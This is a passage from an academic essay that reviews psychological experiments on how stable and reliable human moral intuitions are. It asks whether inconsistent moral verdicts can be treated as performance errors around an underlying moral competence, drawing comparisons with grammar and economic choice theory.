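
This helps to explain why McDonald and colleagues think moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton does. She left out the disease problem because it asks which program people favour, which may differ from asking which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count decisions on behalf of other people as moral judgments, so the two reviews cover largely different experiments. If she is right about the disease problem, we can infer little about moral verdicts from the pooled figure, but if they are right, her review omits the largest body of evidence.

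The effect was about the same online and in person (0.50 in both) and among students and non-students (0.52 and 0.46). This is weak evidence against carelessness as the main cause, since people taking a survey at home are probably more distracted than people in a laboratory.

The pooled result supports Sinnott-Armstrong in that the bias replicates and averaging cannot remove it, but the bias is not large. If the corrected figure is right, the difference of nine points guarantees only four or five wrong judgments in every 100. Dwyer and colleagues predicted that moral judgments would be largely immune to context, and an average effect of 0.22 is not a bad result for them. But the disease problem, with an average effect of 0.55 before correction, looks like an exception that they need to explain.

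### Order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented the same dilemmas in opposite orders and asked people to rate their agreement with an action from −5 to +5. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalysed their data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. The average rating for throwing the switch was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came after two cases in which someone kills a healthy person to save five others, by scanning the victim's brain or by taking their organs. The ratings of those two cases hardly depended on the order. In another set, which contained only trolley cases, order affected the rating of the switch but not of the footbridge. Lanteri and colleagues found the same, as their percentages in the table show.

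Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a rule that fits all of these results. An earlier case changes the judgment of a later one only if people condemn the act in the earlier case and would otherwise accept the one in the later case. The researchers expected the effect to be stronger when neighbouring cases are similar, so they placed three intermediate trolley cases between the push and the switch.

Demaree-Cotton reports that when people started with the most acceptable case, 32% said that the agent, Karl, should not throw the switch. When they started with the push, 68% said he should not. Judgments of the three intermediate cases shifted by 28 to 40 points, but judgments of the push barely changed, with 76% and 80% against it in the two orders. Only 25 people judged the cases in each order, so the true difference for the switch could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points. The direction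 of the shift is more trustworthy than its size because it matches the earlier experiments.

The shift goes in one direction, so it is a bias. It suits defenders of moral competence better than most biases do, because it suggests which verdict has been disturbed. People judge the push the same way wherever it appears, but they judge the switch differently after reading about something worse. A defender could say that people's judgment of the switch on its own reflects what they really know about it.

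But other explanations fit the asymmetry just as well. On Greene's theory, the emotional response to the push may persist when people judge the switch. Consistency reasoning, as Kumar and Campbell describe it, could also produce the asymmetry. Wiegmann and colleagues use judgments of cases in isolation as their baseline, which is sensible for measuring an order effect but does not show that people judge better without another case for comparison.

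### Disgust and foreign languages

Defenders of moral competence cite bad smells as an example of interference, but the effect of smells on moral judgment is doubtful. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled experiments in which something unrelated to the case disgusted people before or while they made a moral judgment. The average effect was *d* = 0.11, and it fell to about zero after a correction for publication bias. The influence that is easiest to call a performance error may therefore hardly exist. The framing effect in the disease problem has been replicated, but nobody can say which answer is the error.

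Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, draws a broader contrast between priming and framing effects. Social psychologists used to report that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change people's judgments. Attempts to replicate these priming effects have failed badly, while framing effects have held up. Knobe thinks framing effects should not count as instability at all. When he considers the disease problem, the certain option seems right to him under one wording and the gamble seems right under the other, yet it also seems impossible that the right answer could differ. He has all three intuitions at once, much as an optical illusion persists after the viewer knows it is one. This supports the view that inconsistent verdicts come from several systems, and it counts against the idea that framing effects are lapses, since a lapse should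 disappear when someone pays attention.

People are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language they learned later in life. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled the experiments and found an average effect of *g* = 0.23 (*g* is *d* with a correction for small samples). The effect was 0.32 for "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge and 0.11 for impersonal ones like the switch. For stories about everyday moral behaviour it was 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero.

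Poor comprehension could produce part of this pattern without any bias. If readers who understand a story less well sometimes guess, approval should move towards 50%. Most people reject the push, so guessing would make approval of it more common. But most people approve of throwing the switch, so guessing should make approval of that less common, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a small increase. In an experiment by Costa and colleagues with 725 people, the effect was 0.59 for the personal dilemma and 0.01 for the impersonal one. Guessing alone therefore cannot explain the results.

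Greene's theory can explain why judgments change in a foreign language if the language weakens the emotional alarm but leaves the comparison of outcomes intact. A competence theorist can treat the foreign language as interference, which seems natural because people don't learn their morality in a language they studied at school. But if the alarm is itself interference, as in the strong version of the theory that Hauser and colleagues first proposed, people show their competence more clearly in the foreign language. If the translation is good, the change is hard to see as a reasonable response, because the facts of the case are the same in both languages.

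### Philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases in different orders to philosophers and non-philosophers. Demaree-Cotton reports their results by level of training. Some of the cases compared harming a person by an act with harming them by an omission, such as taking away their oxygen and not giving them any. Participants also said whether they accepted that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The table gives the percentage who agreed in each of two orders, and an asterisk marks differences that were not significant.

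| | Non-academics | Academics in other fields | Philosophers | Philosophers with a PhD in ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act and the omission are equivalent (oxygen) | 21 / 37 | 18 / 34 | 17 / 29 | 20 / 29* |
| The act and the omission are equivalent (vest) | 44 / 33 | 42 / 23 | 38 / 25 | 38 / 17 |
| Killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect | 46 / 53 | 51 / 55* | 62 / 46 | 59 / 40* |

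Training in philosophy did not reliably reduce the effect of case order on judgments. Ethicists showed the smallest shift of any group on the oxygen cases and the largest on the vest cases, but their figures are the least precise because they were the smallest group.

The answers about the principle are more troubling. Philosophers accepted it more often after starting with side-effect cases, a pattern Cushman and Greene also described. Non-academics shifted by only seven points, in the other direction. Philosophers may be better than other people at fitting their principles to their verdicts, including verdicts shifted by the order of the cases. If so, the method of reflective equilibrium can turn a temporary bias into a general principle. However, order made no significant difference to whether philosophers accepted another principle, that killing is worse than letting die.

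Encouraging philosophers to reflect did not remove the effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiments either. A later preregistered experiment, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, participants judged whether a man should make loud noises that would divert a shark, with the result worded either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed". Some of the framings affected the philosophers too, though in some cases slightly less than they affected the laypeople.

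These results count against philosophers' hope that their training makes their intuitions reliable. They are less of a problem for competence theorists, who never claimed that philosophers had more moral competence than other people. But they give less reason to expect that trained people can recover moral competence through careful reflection.

### The same question a week later

In their retest study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how much moral judgments change when the wording and order of the dilemmas stay the same. In the first two of three weekly rounds, 288 people rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". Only the agents' names differed between these rounds.

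About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points. In 14% of cases the second rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint, so that someone who had said the agent should act now said the agent should not, or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Nearly half of the participants (46%) never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one, and 21% reversed two or more.

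The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If each rating consists of a stable part and independent noise, the stable part accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between people. Under the same assumption, the average of three weekly ratings would have a reliability of about 0.85. This fits what defenders of moral competence would expect, which is noise around something stable. But the stable part could equally be a lasting bias, or a habit of choosing a certain part of the scale, rather than moral knowledge.

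Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be hard, so judgments of them might be unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected this and compared these judgments with answers to two questionnaires about general moral views. The answers were about as stable as the judgments. In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, but they correlated people's averages over five dilemmas. Averages should be more stable than single ratings, so the two studies probably agree less closely than the matching figures suggest.

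Verdicts were more stable in some dilemmas than in others. Ratings changed least (30%) when a surgeon could cut a healthy patient's artery to get organs for five others, and most (56%) when someone could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Only 8% of participants reversed their verdict on the surgeon, but those who did moved by an average of 4.6 points out of a possible six. Someone who shifts that far on whether a surgeon should kill a patient has probably misread the question or the scale, so these reversals look like performance errors. In the gas case, 20% reversed their verdict, and by a smaller distance, which looks more like the result of having no firm view.

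Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. About 16% of those who returned for a third round said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind. These people accounted for about 17% of the changes in rating, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings.

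The changes also did not usually last. The odds of changing a rating between the second and third rounds were about three times as high for people who had already changed it between the first and second. This would be true if, for example, 57% of the people who had changed a rating changed it again, compared with 30% of those who had not. Someone with a settled view who slips once should return to it, which counts as a second change. Someone with no settled view should also change again, but with no tendency to return to the first rating. To tell these two people apart, a researcher would have to check whether the third rating usually matched the first, rather than only count the changes.

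Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the instability may be measurement error, and that people might judge real dilemmas more consistently than fictional ones. They argue that how much error is tolerable depends on the use, as an error of a centimetre is acceptable in a garden shed but not in a spaceship. Some psychologists use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and with this much instability about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

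Their results also show a limit of Knobe's account. A person may have two stable but conflicting intuitions about the disease problem, each tied to a wording, but this does not explain why people reverse a sixth or a seventh of their verdicts when the wording stays the same. These reversals provide a baseline for experiments that show the same people two versions of a case. If 30% of participants reverse their verdict between two wordings, nearly half of those reversals may have nothing to do with the wording.

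### Seeing both cases together

If inconsistent judgments are slips, people should correct them when they get the chance. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings differed in 62% of the pairs. This inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, because the ratings in those pairs differed by an average of about 1.7 points, and some of that difference is the noise that appears whenever people rate anything twice.

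The participants then judged the cases again. Some saw them one at a time, as before, and others saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw their own earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. People fully resolved 38% of their inconsistencies when they saw the cases separately, 52% when they saw them together, and 51% with the extra question. Across all three groups, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent as before.

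Defenders of moral competence predicted this improvement, but it fits Kumar and Campbell's theory of consistency reasoning equally well. Some people may also have wanted to look consistent, since two similar cases on one screen strongly hint at what the experimenter is studying. The performance-error view also predicts that different people will give up the same verdict, but inconsistency is measured as the distance between two ratings, which cannot show whether they did.

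People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but many recognised one and left it alone, and others reduced one without recognising it. Recognition may be a poor test anyway. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with samples representative of the UK population, in which people spotted inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. Someone who stands by two conflicting verdicts may therefore have missed the conflict rather than considered it and accepted both.

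Showing people two cases together can also change their verdicts instead of just making them consistent. *Moral preference reversals*, a 2024 paper, reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two acts side by side, the order reversed. The method of asking determined which act people rated worse, which fits Slovic's idea that people construct their answers as they go. A competence theorist might reply that people judge better when they see both acts, because it is hard to tell whether a number of lives is large without another number to compare it with. But a comparison can also make people pay too much attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which here is the number of lives.

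## Identifying a competence without assuming its content

To say whether people judge better with one act in front of them or with two, a competence theorist has to know what their competence implies about those acts. The only direct evidence is the judgments people make, and some of those are supposed to be errors. The theorist is relying on two definitions that refer to each other:

1. A judgment is a performance error if it departs from what the person's competence implies because something interfered.
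2. A person's competence is the system of principles that best accounts for their judgments, leaving out the performance errors.

Nobody can pick out the errors without knowing the competence, or work out the competence without knowing which judgments are errors.

Any starting guess about the content of moral competence leads to a consistent result if we count the judgments that conflict with it as errors. About 48% of Mikhail's respondents said that Ned may divert the trolley onto the loop. If we assume that everyone's competence forbids this, we count those 48% as mistaken, and all the remaining judgments support our assumption. If we assume that it permits this, we count the other 52% as mistaken, and the remaining judgments again support our assumption. The familiar complaint that defenders of moral grammar can dismiss any awkward intuition is an objection to this circularity.

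The majority can be wrong whenever something pushes most people the same way, as framing effects do. Choosing the competence that counts the fewest judgments as errors is therefore unreliable. In Ned's case, that rule favours the prohibition by four percentage points. A linguist who followed it would have to call the sentence about the nurse, the patient and the doctor ungrammatical, because most readers cannot make sense of it.

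### How linguists get out of the circle

Linguists can defend their verdict on the nested sentence because they have evidence about memory that doesn't come from judgments about grammar. "The nurse the patient the doctor treated thanked went home" reports the same three events as "The doctor treated the patient who thanked the nurse who went home" and has the same number of relative clauses, but the second sentence is easy to follow because it puts less strain on memory. Psychologists can measure how much people hold in memory by having them repeat lists of digits, so they can predict which sentences readers will fail to understand without asking anyone which sentences are grammatical.

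The same theory predicts errors in the opposite direction, because readers who lose track of the nouns should sometimes fail to notice that a verb is missing. Gibson and Thomas (1999) found that English readers rated nested sentences of this kind about as highly when the middle verb was missing as when the sentence was complete. An example is "The nurse the patient the doctor treated went home", which is ungrammatical because "the patient" has no verb. The theory of memory therefore does more than excuse some judgments that conflict with the grammar, since it also predicts when people will accept sentences that the grammar rules out.

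Moral psychology needs a comparable theory of the interfering factor, one that rests on evidence other than moral verdicts and predicts which way the verdicts will go wrong. This is harder to get than it was for grammar. Kürthy, who defends the comparison between morality and language, points out that a sentence strikes people as ungrammatical when their mental analysis of it fails, whereas a judgment that an act is wrong results from a successful analysis. A reader who gets lost in a nested sentence therefore usually knows it, but someone whose moral verdict was shifted by the word "kill" still reaches a complete verdict, which may feel no different from any other.

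Kürthy compares a theory of competence to a model of the human skeleton, which leaves out the extra finger that some people are born with. He argues that only stable, widely shared patterns are worth modelling. This criterion works for fingers because almost everybody has ten. But when respondents split 48 to 52 over Ned, we can't tell by counting answers which one the theory should leave out.

### What repeated answers can reveal

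A theorist can learn something by repeating a question, without assuming which answer is right. Suppose researchers ask a large group whether a bystander may push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, then ask again in the same words a week later, and 20% of people change their verdict.

Suppose each person has a fixed underlying verdict, and each answer independently misreports it with the same probability *e*. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If two answers differ 20% of the time, *e* is 11.3%. The majority of three answers misreports the verdict only when at least two of them are slips, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or 3.5%.

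The equation has another solution, an error rate of 88.7%, at which nearly everybody reports the opposite of what they think. No amount of retesting can rule this out. Theorists reject it because they assume that people express their underlying verdict more often than not. This assumption about how answers relate to competence is sensible, but it cannot be inferred from the answers themselves.

The 20% could also have other causes. One person in five might really change their underlying verdict each week, with nobody making slips. Or 60% of people might have a fixed view while the other 40% have none and in effect toss a coin each time.

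| What lies behind the answers | Weeks 1 and 2 differ | Weeks 1 and 3 differ | Two yes, two no over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable verdicts, 11.3% slips | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Verdicts that change, 20% a week | 20% | 32% | 17% |
| 40% toss a coin, 60% never vary | 20% | 20% | 15% |

A third week of answers separates real change from slips. If verdicts drift, some people switch back in the third week while others switch for the first time, so disagreement with the first week grows from 20% to 32%. If people only slip, it stays at 20%. A result in between would point to a mixture. For example, 26% would fit 10% of people changing their underlying verdict each week and each answer having a 6.7% chance of being a slip.

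The coin-tossers are harder to detect, because over three weeks they produce the same pattern of answers as people who slip. They can only be detected in the fourth week, when 15% of the group would have said yes twice and no twice, compared with 6% if everybody had a view. This matters because a competence theorist wants to say that 3.5% of the majority answers are wrong, but a coin-tosser has no view that the majority answer could get right or wrong.

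In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study, the odds that participants changed a rating were about three times as high if they had changed it the week before. In this model, pure slips would make the odds seven times as high, and pure drift would make no difference. Their figure falls in between, but the comparison is rough because they measured changes on a seven-point scale, not reversals of a verdict.

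Suppose the researchers also change the wording. In the second week they ask whether the bystander may *kill* the stranger by pushing him, so that five people survive, and 35% of people give a different verdict than they did a week earlier. Assume again that underlying verdicts are stable and that people sometimes slip. Of the people whose underlying verdict is the same under both wordings, 20% will give different answers because of slips. Of those whose underlying verdict depends on the wording, 80% will give different answers, since their answers match only when exactly one is a slip. If *f* is the proportion whose underlying verdict depends on the wording, then 0.20(1 − *f*) + 0.80*f* = 0.35, and *f* is 25%.

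Out of 100 people, 45 might approve of the push under both wordings, 30 might reject it under both, and 25 might approve of it under the "save" wording and reject it under the "kill" wording. Asking everyone the "save" question many times and taking each person's majority answer would show ever more precisely that 70 approve, and doing the same with the "kill" question would show that 45 do. Repetition removes the slips but leaves the 25-person gap between the two wordings.

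A competence theorist will say that one of the two answers from each of those 25 people is an error. There are more than 33 million ways to choose which answers are the errors, and all of them fit the data equally well. Counting errors does not help, because under every choice exactly one wording misleads each person. Some of the 25 may also have a competence that implies nothing about the case. The researchers need another kind of evidence, which they might look for in several places.

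### Distracting people and hurrying them

Memory limits explain why people fail on nested sentences, so researchers might try overloading people's memory while they make moral judgments. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the original experiment, in which participants read a dilemma as it appeared one character at a time and pressed a key whenever they saw a 5 among the digits scrolling underneath. Greene and colleagues predicted that this would make people slower to approve of sacrificing someone, less likely to approve, or both. Participants became slower but approved just as often, like a reader who takes longer over a nested sentence and still gets it right.

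Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 such studies with about 14,000 participants. Some gave people a pattern of dots to memorise, others tired them out beforehand, and others told them to think carefully or made them answer quickly. The average effect was *g* = 0.06 in the direction Greene's theory predicts, which was not quite statistically significant. If opinion on a dilemma is evenly divided, an effect this size means roughly 51% approval in one group and 49% in the other. Corrections for publication bias pushed the estimate slightly below zero.

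*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* treats the question as open because some experiments with dot patterns found fewer approvals of sacrifice. Other experiments point in the opposite direction. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people chose the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas when they had to hurry and 45.3% when they had to wait, but the difference was not significant.

Perhaps the manipulations failed to stop people from thinking. The average effect was larger, 0.11, in studies that checked their manipulations and found that they had worked, though Rehren found no significant difference between these studies and the rest. He replies that if the manipulations usually failed, the experiments are no evidence for Greene's theory either. That is fair, but in that case the null result is also no evidence that moral judgment is robust, as a competence theorist might want to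 conclude.

Another problem is that these studies look for a shift towards or away from approving of the sacrifice, but a lapse could change a verdict in either direction. Suppose a memory task gives everyone a 10% chance of misreporting their verdict. If 90% would otherwise approve, approval falls to 82%, which an experiment could detect. If 50% would otherwise approve, approval stays at 50%, however many people slip. Greene and colleagues recommended testing the theory on dilemmas that divide people, where random slips are hardest to detect. A better test of performance error would have the same people judge the same case twice while distracted and twice while not, and count the reversals in each condition.

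The verdicts of 25 people depend on the wording. If people with plenty of time and no distractions gave the "kill" answer under both wordings, while hurried people's answers changed with the wording, a theorist would have some reason to blame haste for the "save" answers. This assumes that people judge better with more time. Psychologists can check that assumption for arithmetic or memory, where there are known answers, but not for moral judgment.

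### Errors that go together

Momentary lapses should cause errors unpredictably, because someone distracted during one problem has no particular reason to be distracted during the next. If the same people keep making errors across different problems, something more lasting is responsible.

Psychologists have tested whether errors in reasoning are momentary lapses. They gave university students problems such as the card selection task that most of Wason and Johnson-Laird's students failed, syllogisms with believable but invalid conclusions, and choices between a large survey of car owners and a friend's vivid story. Students who went wrong on one kind of problem tended to go wrong on others, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.40 among the tasks. In a sample of more than 500 students, a combined score on seven tasks correlated at 0.55 with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions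 test. Momentary lapses therefore explain only a small part of the errors.

This pattern rules out the simple defence that reasoning errors are scattered accidents around a correct average, but it does not refute the view that people are competent reasoners. A reader who gets lost in one nested sentence will get lost in the next, yet the cause is a limit on memory, not ignorance of English. A defender of competence can likewise treat a lasting limit on processing as interference. The correlation with SAT scores supports this for some tasks, because people with more capacity did better.

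The method gives the competence theorist a more favourable result when applied to moral judgment, at least for retesting. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, people reversed 14% of their verdicts. If each reversal had been an independent accident, about 40% of people would have reversed none of their six verdicts and 20% would have reversed two or more. The actual figures were 46% and 21%. Reversals were only slightly more concentrated in particular people than chance would produce, so there was probably no large group who were unstable about everything. This pattern is consistent with occasional slips, but also with each person having no settled view on one or two cases, which differed from person to person.

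In the experiments on reasoning, logic and probability theory determined which responses counted as errors, and even those standards were open to dispute. In one problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The standard answer is that someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Students who ignored the rarity of the disease and gave a very high figure had higher test scores on average than those who answered near 2%. Researchers could take this as a sign that the problem is badly posed or that the standard answer needs defending. A similar result about moral verdicts would be harder to interpret, since intelligent people's moral judgments are not obviously a better guide to anybody else's competence.

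### Giving people a chance to reconsider

Perhaps the people who gave the answers can say which were mistakes. Economists have argued about this since 1952, when Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some lotteries and Savage's choices broke a rule of his own theory. The table shows a pair of problems like Allais's, with invented prizes and 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
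|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe option | €10 | €10 | €10 |
| Problem 1, risky option | €16 | nothing | €10 |
| Problem 2, safe option | €10 | €10 | nothing |
| Problem 2, risky option | €16 | nothing | nothing |

Savage's sure-thing principle implies that tickets 26 to 100 should not affect the choice, because within each problem they pay the same whichever option a person picks. Without those tickets the two problems are identical, so anyone who takes the safe option in one should take it in the other. Many people take the safe option in problem 1, where it guarantees €10, and the risky one in problem 2, where they will probably win nothing with either option. Savage first chose this way too, but after thinking about it he changed his answer and concluded that he had made an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

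Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make choices like these, showed each of them an argument against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Breaking Savage's rule was still the most common pattern. An experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real money. After reading an argument against their choice, 32 of the 60 people who had broken the rule followed it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it. Although 65 people changed sides, the number breaking the rule only went from 60 to 61.

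Other experimenters have found people more willing to admit to mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Of their participants, 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three-quarters of those then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this method, which explains the rules in the abstract before anyone chooses, with confronting people directly about what they have chosen. The two methods have led researchers to different conclusions about the same principle, so the result of reflection may depend on how people are prompted to reflect.

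Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine Savage's reasoning in light of behavioural economists' claims to identify people's latent preferences, roughly the preferences they would have acted on if they had not made mistakes. A latent preference is the economist's counterpart to an underlying verdict. Savage presumably felt that he had discovered what he had preferred all along. But he got there by applying the principle that Allais was questioning, and someone who found Allais's argument more convincing could have used it to "correct" choices in the opposite direction, as a third of the rule-followers in Osnabrück did.

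Still, reconsidering could provide evidence about moral competence if people converged. Researchers could take the 25 people whose verdict depends on the wording, give half the best case for the push and half the best case against it, then swap the arguments and ask again. If nearly everyone settled on the same verdict whichever argument came first, it would be reasonable to think they had been closer to that verdict all along. If they agreed with whichever argument they heard last, reflection would have produced their verdict rather than uncovered it. But people might also converge because one argument is more persuasive.

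### Testing whether choices fit together

Researchers can also test whether a person's judgments are consistent with one another without asking whether any of them is right. Economists test purchases this way. If a shopper chooses apples over pears on one occasion and pears over apples on another, with both fruits at the same price each time, no fixed preference explains both purchases unless the shopper does not care which fruit they get.

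Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this idea to a war dilemma. One country can shorten a war by bombing the other's civilians, and the more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers. Unlike trolley cases, most scenarios allowed compromises, such as killing some civilians to save some soldiers.

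Suppose a woman sacrifices two million civilians in one scenario to save four million soldiers. In another, sacrificing two million civilians would save seven million soldiers, and she spares all the civilians. No fixed way of weighing civilians against soldiers explains both answers, since anyone who thinks the sacrifice worthwhile for four million should think so for seven million. Most contradictions in the experiment are less obvious and only appear when we compare several choices. The formal test, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, counts all of them, and one person could produce up to 152.

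Simulated participants who answered at random produced a median of 61 contradictions. Those who responded to the numbers as the real participants did on average, but chose each answer independently, produced 45. Of the 1,745 real participants, 71% produced none in the main version, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers wanted the war. Only 39% of simulated participants who were perfectly coherent except for one random slip produced none. Most of the real participants who chose compromises also produced no contradictions.

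This test avoids the circularity better than anything so far, because it requires no opinion about how many soldiers a civilian is worth. It shows that most people's answers in one sitting were not noise. At the retest error rate of 11.3% per answer, someone would make more than two slips in 21 answers on average, but these participants behaved as if they made fewer than one. The theory of Guzmán and colleagues may explain the difference. It holds that the mind works out how to weigh the competing values in the situation at hand and then discards that weighing. People would then be consistent for a quarter of an hour but could still give different answers a week later.

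That explanation is awkward for a competence theorist who hopes to find lasting verdicts, because only the system that constructs the weighing would last. Participants also judged a version in which either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the estimated weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians supported it. These changes in the story are morally relevant, so the shifts in weight are not framing effects, and most people were coherent within each version. But the shifts show that one person can be perfectly coherent twice with different weights.

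The same could happen with different wordings. A man might weigh lives one way throughout a series of questions about saving and another way throughout a series about killing, without contradicting himself in either. Coherence also doesn't favour any particular content. Someone who always spares the civilians, however many soldiers die, passes the coherence test perfectly, as does someone who always bombs them.

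Guzmán and colleagues also draw conclusions about the mechanism. Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional alarm against harming people produces a demand that cannot be traded off against other values, which would rule out compromises. Greene replied to the experiment by saying that the dual-process theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgments. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and other members of the same team answer that the theory must also explain why the compromises are coherent. In their view, no version of it includes a step that works out the best available option.

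They are right that the theory did not predict this, but their case that only an unconscious weighing system could produce coherent compromises is weaker. They argue that no inflexible rule could do it, and that deliberate reasoning could not either, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between options. But a person who follows the simple rule of always sacrificing half the civilians to save half the soldiers makes the same choices as someone who maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so apart from rounding they never contradict themselves. This rule cannot explain the average answers, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. It does show that coherent answers can come from something much simpler than a system for weighing values.

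### Taking away a suspected cause

If researchers suspect that something interferes with a judgment, they can remove it and see whether the judgment changes. Knobe's work on side effects shows how much this method can establish. In his 2003 experiment, participants read about a company chairman who hears that a programme will increase profits but harm the environment, says he does not care about the environment, and approves it. 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would *help* the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

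Many philosophers think that whether someone did a thing intentionally depends on their state of mind, and the chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories. People may judge the stories differently because anger at the chairman who does harm distorts their otherwise sound judgment about intention. Young and colleagues (2006) tested this explanation on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the kind of damage that made patients more willing to approve of smothering the crying baby. If anger caused the difference between harming and helping, these patients' blunted emotions should have reduced it, but they showed the same difference as everyone else.

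Guglielmo and Malle (2010) suspected that the form of the question affected the answers. Participants who can only say whether the chairman acted intentionally may say yes because saying no seems to excuse him. When participants could choose among several descriptions of what he did, they rarely called the harm intentional, and they distinguished harming the environment knowingly from harming it intentionally.

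These results indicate that the kind of emotion those patients lack is probably not responsible for the judgments, while the limited choice of answers probably is, at least in part. But something can help cause a judgment without interfering with it. Covering one eye changes how a person judges distances, but this does not show that the eye had been interfering. Knobe himself came to think that moral considerations are part of the ordinary competence people use to understand each other's actions, and so that there is no underlying, morally neutral judgment of intention.

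In Mikhail's account, the mind works out what an agent intended before it applies any moral rule. If people's sense of what is bad already affects what they see as intended, part of the moral judgment comes before the stage that is supposed to supply its input. Calling the 82% a performance error would protect Mikhail's order, and would need a reason other than the theory of moral grammar.

The wording of the footbridge question raises the same difficulty. In the invented example, 25 people change their verdict when researchers remove the word "kill" from the question. This proves that the word affected them. The dispute is over whether it distracted them from the five people on the track or reminded them that pushing a man off a bridge amounts to killing him.

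### Brain damage and recovery

The six patients Koenigs and colleagues studied gave unusual answers only on the personal dilemmas that divide healthy people. A general decline in a single capacity would more likely have caused scattered mistakes, including on the easy cases.

Selective damage is therefore good evidence that moral judgment has several parts, but it does not show which of them belong to the competence. If the emotional alarm is part of moral knowledge, the patients lost some of that knowledge; if it is not, they lost a source of interference. Or they may have kept all of their moral knowledge but lost something they needed to use it, just as a person who loses their speech after a stroke can still write grammatical sentences. All three explanations fit the same answers about the baby.

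Chomsky has pointed to a way of distinguishing lost knowledge of a language from lost access to it. Someone who cannot speak or understand anything after a head injury may recover completely as the injury heals, without relearning the language. In that case, the knowledge must have been there all along. Researchers cannot apply this test to permanent damage, but they can apply it to temporary disturbances. In one of the studies Rehren pooled, 26 people judged moral dilemmas when rested and after going without sleep. If people's verdicts changed when they were exhausted and changed back after a good night's sleep, tiredness had not altered whatever produces their normal verdicts, and the theorist would have a principled reason to discard the verdicts they gave when exhausted.

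This would not make the rested verdicts free of error, because a lasting bias would reappear in them. After sleeping, the 25 people in the invented example would still approve of the push that saves five people and reject the push that kills one.

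## From a description of competence to moral authority

If researchers overcame these difficulties and found out exactly what someone's moral competence contains, they could show her which of her judgments depart from it. These would be atypical of her, because the principles she normally draws on imply different judgments. She might still ask whether those judgments are morally mistaken, and why she should change them.

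This second question doesn't arise for grammar. Some people in the southern United States say "I might could help you". If their linguistic competence allows two modal verbs in a row, the sentence is grammatical in their dialect. A speaker who denies this, perhaps because of a strict schoolteacher, is wrong about her own dialect. An employer's dislike of the sentence doesn't make it ungrammatical, because grammaticality in a dialect depends only on what its speakers know.

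The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Rawls that agreement does not settle what is right in the way it settles what is grammatical. Suppose nearly everyone in a slave-owning society calmly judged slavery permissible, and that this followed from their competence. The few who condemned it would still have been right. Moral theories can also change people's moral judgments, whereas a linguist's theory does not make people start to hear a sentence as ungrammatical. Cohen's argument that competence cannot fall short of the norms would remove the gap between competence and what is right in ethics too, but only by making the critics of slavery wrong by definition.

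### Describing and justifying

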